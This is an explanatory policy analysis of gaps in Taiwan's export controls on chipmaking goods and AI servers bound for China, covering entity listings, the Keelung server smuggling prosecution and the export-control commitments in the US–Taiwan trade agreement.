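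Nusca (2025), in *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, mentions reports from about two years before the listing that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants in mainland China. The listing covers only part of this business, as the table shows for sales with no other warning sign.

| Transaction | Taiwanese law before the listing | Taiwanese law after it |
|---|---|---|
| A chip on the control lists, shipped to Huawei | Permit needed | Permit needed, with a slower review |
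| An unlisted chemical or spare part, shipped from Taiwan to SMIC | No permit | Permit needed |
| The same part, shipped to a factory company that is not on the entity list | No permit | No permit |
| Taiwanese engineers sent to install equipment for SMIC, taking no goods or controlled technology | Apparently no permit | Apparently no permit |
| Equipment that a contractor buys in China for a plant there | No export from Taiwan | No export from Taiwan |

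The last three rows matter for factory construction. Much of what a builder provides is design, labour and project management, and it can buy many of its materials locally. If the client is a separate company set up to own the plant, even pipes and pumps shipped from Taiwan need no permit unless that company is listed or something else about the order looks suspicious. The entity list does not restrict this work, though other Taiwanese laws, such as those on investment in China, may restrict some of it.

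The penalties are also fairly weak, because listing a company does not extend the restricted-area rules for China beyond the twelve categories of chipmaking equipment. Shipping anything else to SMIC without a permit is only an administrative breach. In July 2026 the legislator Chung Chia-pin (鍾佳濱) complained that twelve categories were far too few, compared with more than ten thousand items controlled for other restricted areas. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, promised to review the categories and add more if necessary, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported.

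How much trade the listing has stopped depends on how many applications officials refuse. If they approve most applications to supply SMIC, the listing mainly adds paperwork and creates a record of who sells what. If they refuse most of them, SMIC has to find other suppliers for goods it could previously buy from Taiwan without asking either government. Figures for permits granted and refused would measure the effect better than the number of names on the list.

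### Affiliates and intermediaries

An entity list works best against companies that buy under their own names. The ministry listed some of Huawei's and SMIC's subsidiaries individually, and the 2022 notice has no rule that extends a listing to every company that a listed party owns. A new or overlooked subsidiary can therefore place an order without triggering the entity-list rule.

Exporters must heed obvious connections to barred companies. The warning signs in the trade agency's 2018 slides include a customer whose name and address resemble those of a company on a government's list of barred parties. This helps exporters spot a subsidiary in the same building as its parent, but does little to expose a company with a new name, a different address and no public link to Huawei.

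Sales through intermediaries raise a similar problem. The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025) says that Taiwanese firms need approval to supply the listed companies "directly or through third parties". That is right if the exporter knows where the goods are going, because the catch-all control covers end users as well as buyers. But the exporter usually learns the end user's identity from the buyer. Sophgo was on neither the US nor the Taiwanese list when it placed its orders with TSMC, so checking its name against them would have found no match.

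Taiwan has responded by listing more of the intermediaries themselves. It added 279 entries in September 2025 and 213 in December, and updated the list again in April 2026. On 9 June 2026 it added 265 more and removed 13, leaving more than 11,480 entries. Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026) puts the June 2026 additions at 145, but the International Trade Administration's own release gives 265.

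The new names came from Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. 林 (2026), in *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡*, describes three groups among them:

- suppliers to Iran's drone and aerospace programmes, several already under US sanctions
- a North Korean computer company and a North Korean bank, which the United States had sanctioned the year before over laundered cybercrime proceeds and sanctions evasion
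- trading and shipping companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that officials suspect of helping others evade sanctions, including an import-export firm in the city of Yiwu

Experts quoted by 林 see the third group as part of a wider shift by governments toward listing middlemen as well as final users. This makes established smuggling routes harder to use. But a trading company is easy to replace, and officials can list one only after learning what it does.

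### Whether Taiwan should copy American listings

Taiwan listed Huawei six years after the United States did, and SMIC four and a half years after. It has still not listed some other companies that the United States listed years ago. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, has been on the US list since 2018 but was not on Taiwan's in August 2026, according to the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), a Taiwanese think tank.

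A DSET researcher argued that month that Taiwan should review the companies the United States listed before 2022, but should not automatically adopt every American designation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026). A Taiwanese firm that trades with a company missing from Taiwan's list does not breach Taiwan's end-user rules merely because the United States has listed that company. US law may still forbid the sale, but only if the goods come under US jurisdiction, and suppliers of chemicals and pipes are the most likely to fall outside it.

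Automatic adoption would close that gap faster and spare Taiwanese officials much research. But it would also tie Taiwan's list to decisions the United States makes partly for its own diplomatic and commercial reasons. *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (TechNews, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June 2026 that the US government was holding back listings, prepared the year before, of more than 100 companies it had identified as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. If Taiwan had only copied the US list, it would also have had to wait to list these companies.

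DSET's approach is therefore better for old listings, where a few more months of review matter little after years of delay. It is less suited to new ones, because a company newly listed by the US can stock up from Taiwan before Taiwan acts. Taiwan could address this by requiring permits for newly listed companies immediately and reviewing each case afterwards. Neither method would cover a buyer that no government has identified, which is one reason for the separate plan, described in Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026), to control AI chips bound for China whoever the customer is.

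## AI chips and servers under Taiwanese law in 2026

The plan to control AI chips for every Chinese customer would close a gap between US and Taiwanese law. In 2026 a Taiwanese company could send an AI server (a computer built around several AI processors, usually for a data centre) to an unlisted Chinese buyer and break US law without committing an export crime in Taiwan. Taiwanese officials warned sellers that such deals might break US rules, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, but prosecutors could only use laws written for other purposes.

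### A server for a Chinese cloud company

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sells a server with B300 processors to a cloud company in Shanghai for use in a commercial data centre. The B300 is an AI processor from the American designer Nvidia, and US rules bar its sale to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

The distributor has to find out whether the server is on Taiwan's control lists. If the older entry for high-performance computers covers it, the distributor needs an export permit.

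The penalty for shipping without an export licence depends on the destination. China is not a restricted area for servers, so the breach is only administrative, with no risk of prison. The distributor could face a trading ban, which is serious for an established exporter but matters much less to a company set up for a single deal.

The catch-all control does not apply, because the user is unlisted and the use has no evident link to weapons. If no entry covers the server either, the distributor can ship it without a permit under Taiwan's export law. US law requires a licence for the same sale, even if the buyer looks harmless.

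### The Keelung case

In Taiwan's first large AI server case, prosecutors have worked around the gap by pursuing suspected document falsification. That was the suspicion when the authorities made their first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers in May 2026. On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people. They include an Nvidia manager, two employees of the American server maker Super Micro, and one employee each from Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026).

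Prosecutors allege that the group ordered 130 Super Micro servers with B300 processors and used false papers to make it appear that a rented facility in Taiwan would house them. On paper this was a domestic sale, with no export for anyone to check. The servers then left, or nearly left, by several routes:

| Alleged route | Servers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 | Delivered |
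| Directly to China | 16 | Delivered |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 | Delivered |
| To a company in Japan | 56 | Stopped by Taiwanese customs |

More than half of the order therefore reached China. Customs officers held the last 56 after noticing irregularities, Taipei Times reported.

The prosecutors charged eight of the nine defendants with forging documents and breach of trust, which means harming someone whose affairs one has a duty to look after, such as an employer. Three defendants also face embezzlement charges, and the ninth defendant's case concerns money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. None of these charges is for sending AI servers to China.

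The choice of charges limits the case's value as a precedent. Prosecutors can punish the alleged lies and the alleged betrayal of Nvidia and Super Micro, but a trader who shipped his own servers to Shanghai with accurate paperwork would have committed neither offence. Smugglers usually have to lie because Nvidia and its partners will not knowingly supply them, so Taiwanese prosecutions depend on the checks that American companies carry out to comply with US law.

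Those checks can fail when an insider helps. According to the prosecutors' document, staff had to inspect the customer's site if it bought more than eight high-end servers, and this order was for 130. The prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the processors. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of two former employees.

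Reports differ on the sentences prosecutors want. PBS, carrying the Associated Press, reported that they sought the five-year maximum for four defendants. The Korea Times, carrying AFP, reported that they sought up to five years for seven and more lenient terms for two who had confessed and cooperated. Both reports can be right if the four are among the seven. The charges are still allegations. Stan (2026), in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*, described the case on 7 December without mentioning a verdict.

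In a separate case, the US Department of Justice announced charges in March 2026 over servers that allegedly passed through Taiwan and South-East Asia to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The main offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

### The argument over China's status

The American indictment embarrassed the Taiwanese government because two of the three defendants were Taiwanese citizens. Lai Chung-chiang, convener of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, a Taipei think tank, complained that officials and prosecutors had done nothing about the problem and could do nothing under the existing rules. Taipei Times reported that Lai wants the government to make China a restricted area again, so that illegal chip exports would become a crime. Lai's colleague Huang Cheng-han added that the chips could strengthen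 China's military, which threatens Taiwan, and its AI industry, which competes with Taiwan's.

The government could act on this quickly, because the economy ministry can change China's status by public notice.

But Lai's remedy would not be enough if AI servers are missing from the control lists. Lai treats advanced chips as SHTC already. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to the list, which suggests that the existing entries do not reliably cover them. Designating a restricted area raises the penalty for exporting listed goods without a permit, but does not add goods to the list. To make the Shanghai sale a crime, the ministry would have to list the server and also treat China as a restricted area for it.

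Lai's proposal is also too broad, because it would apply the stricter rules to every listed item bound for China, including ordinary chips that no one is trying to keep from Chinese buyers. Chips and parts for information and communications products make up more than 80 per cent of Taiwan's exports to China, according to 商傳媒. Many of these are not on any control list, but firms that sell the listed ones would lose the easier permit procedures. The ministry could avoid most of this by adding AI chips and servers as new categories alongside the twelve for chipmaking equipment.

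Officials have worried about the cost of even a narrow control. Taiwanese companies assemble many of the world's AI servers. The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 per cent in early trading after Bloomberg reported in June that tougher controls were under consideration. The reaction was mild, and the rule would affect sales that US law already forbids. Delays to legal orders elsewhere may cost more. After the United States tightened its own rules in November, Gigabyte paused some server orders for South-East Asia, which accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business, while it waited for export approval.

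Beijing's reaction is harder to predict. When Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's governing party of "kneeling" to the United States. In April 2026 China introduced rules that extend the reach of its anti-sanctions measures beyond its borders. Wu Chia-hsun, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, warns that Taiwanese engineers working in cities such as Shanghai could face penalties or be unable to leave.

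Taiwan's government has also been reluctant to use chip exports as diplomatic leverage. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, but reversed the decision after two days. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors. Controls on AI chips have a stronger justification than the South African restriction, because they concern what China could do with the chips.

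### The export-control clauses of the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade

The United States wants the diversion stopped and has written this aim into the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with Taiwan in February 2026. The two sides signed through the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which serve as embassies in the absence of formal diplomatic relations. Under the wider deal, the United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent in exchange for investment and other commitments.

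Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* contains the main export-control commitments. Taiwan must:

- align with US export controls in force and prevent companies from "backfilling" them, which means taking over sales that American companies have had to give up
- issue further rules to stop the diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items to "covered nations", a term in US law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea
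- align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule on semiconductors
- set up effective administrative and criminal enforcement against export-control breaches and smuggling
- begin the legal reforms needed for a catch-all control based on national security, beyond weapons of mass destruction, and for controls on intangible technology
- consult the United States regularly with a view to restricting dealings with parties on the US Entity List and the US Treasury's sanctions lists

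Several of these commitments address weaknesses in Taiwan's existing system. A catch-all control for national security could cover the Shanghai cloud company if officials judged that its computing power threatened Taiwan, without their having to identify a weapon. A control on intangible technology could cover some of the know-how that Taiwanese engineers take to Chinese chip factories. The commitment on criminal enforcement is hard to reconcile with a system that only fines people for sending AI chips to China.

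The commitment on the US Entity List is weaker. Taiwan has agreed only to consult about restrictions, so it can still decide case by case whether to adopt an American listing.

Article 5.2 sets no performance threshold for AI chips and no deadline for any of its export-control commitments. The agreement does set deadlines for some other commitments. Taiwan has six months from entry into force to accept American approvals of medical devices, and three years to ban certain recruitment fees for migrant workers.

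The agreement was not yet in force in late November 2026. It takes effect the day after both sides confirm that they have completed their internal procedures. On 26 November, the deputy premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the government would send it to the legislature once the United States had finished a separate tariff investigation and Taiwan had confirmed its 15 per cent rate (謝, 2026, *美車何時進口零關稅？*). The American procedure was due to continue into early 2027.

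Taiwan is therefore not yet legally bound by Article 5.2, but the Foreign Trade Act already lets the ministry add goods to the SHTC list by public notice. The broader catch-all control may take longer because legal reforms are expected under the agreement. The United States also has leverage before the agreement takes effect, because it has not yet made a final decision on the tariff rate that Taiwan wants to secure.

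### Plans from June to December 2026

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the performance limit Taiwan was considering in June would apply to sales to all Chinese customers. One source said Taiwan had agreed to follow the general American approach but had not decided how closely, and that senior officials on both sides still had to approve the details. The ministry confirmed only that it was discussing controls on advanced chips with the United States.

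Minister Kung went further in an interview on 12 October, saying that some Taiwanese controls would "correspond to American ones" because of commitments in the trade agreement, Tom's Hardware reported. Kung also said that sending restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, but gave no starting date, according to Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026). This implies that Taiwan would change both the control list and China's restricted status for these goods, unless the legislature amends the Act's penalties.

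By early November, the ministry also planned to align with the US foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Taiwan could require a permit for the same chips, destinations and users as the American rule, but only when goods leave Taiwan. It could instead claim authority over goods made abroad, as the American rule does, including servers that a factory in Mexico builds with Taiwanese chips. The first approach would be much easier to enforce, because Taiwanese customs officers can inspect the goods. The agreement does not specify which approach Taiwan has to adopt.

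On 6 December the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips". It gave no details and did not answer AFP's questions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. The ministry also said it was working with the United States on suspected diversion of AI servers through third countries. Several cases had reached judicial investigation, and officials had held 18 sessions that year to remind companies of Taiwanese and foreign export rules, Stan reported.

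The ministry's statement came two days after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules. Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1 per cent the next trading day. The ministry was under pressure to respond, so its statement is weak evidence that a new rule was close.

| Measure | Status on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annual revision of the control lists, adding 18 items | In force since February 2026, without the American AI chip threshold |
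| Agreement on Reciprocal Trade | Signed in February 2026, not in force |
| Performance threshold for AI chip sales to all Chinese customers | Reported in June from unnamed sources |
| AI servers and advanced chips on the SHTC list, with criminal penalties for exports to China | Announced by the minister in October, no date |
| Alignment with the US foreign direct product rule | Planned |

As of early December, none of the measures aimed specifically at AI computing power had become law, so a server shipment to an unlisted Chinese company had the same legal status as before the Keelung arrests.

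### How much a new listing would catch

If Taiwan listed AI servers, exporters would normally need a permit for any destination, so they would have to identify the end user even for a sale to Indonesia or Japan. If imported servers needed a US re-export licence, Taiwanese officials could ask to see it before granting the permit. Customs could also stop a shipment without first finding a forged document.

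The criminal penalty would be harder to apply. Only 16 of the 130 servers in the Keelung case allegedly went directly to China. The other 114 went, or were about to go, to Indonesia or Japan, which are not restricted areas. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that an export to Indonesia was really an export to China, or the ministry would have to write the new rule to cover indirect shipments explicitly. The 2022 notice on restricted areas does not mention Hong Kong, another common stop on the way to China.

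Permit officers would also depend on the buyer's assurances, and a smuggler who can deceive Nvidia's compliance staff may be able to deceive a Taiwanese official too. Listing the servers would still help, because the smuggler would have to deceive one more reviewer, and Taiwan's missions abroad could check suspicious buyers.

### Following US rules instead of a shared list

Controls on AI chips would come from a bilateral commitment to follow American rules, unlike the controls that Taiwan copies from Wassenaar and related bodies. The older lists would remain, and Article 5.2 still mentions cooperation through the existing multilateral bodies.

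The change affects how quickly controls can change, because the United States can revise its rules without the consensus required under Wassenaar. It has revised its AI chip controls several times since 2022. The wording of the agreement suggests that Taiwan would have to follow later US revisions. The text defines "existing" as in effect on the day the agreement enters into force, but it refers to US controls "in force", not "existing" US controls, which would have fixed them at that date.

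Under the trade agreement, Taiwan would also face consequences for falling behind, whereas nobody can punish a non-member for copying the Wassenaar lists late. If Taiwan breaches the agreement, the United States can respond with measures under its own law, after consultations where practicable. The agreement does not prevent the United States from imposing new tariffs on security grounds. Taiwan also has an incentive to cooperate, because the United States may take its cooperation into account when applying US export controls to Taiwan.

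In return, Taiwan gets regular consultations, which it has never had as a non-member of Wassenaar. But it has no veto over American decisions, and Article 5.2 does not guarantee it information about licences the United States has refused.

The hardest cases may come when the United States loosens its controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and later that year it allowed some sales to resume. If Taiwan had already copied the stricter rule, its permit requirement would have stayed in place until the ministry changed it or approved the sales. Taiwan would have had to choose between following the American decision and keeping the chips from a country that threatens it.
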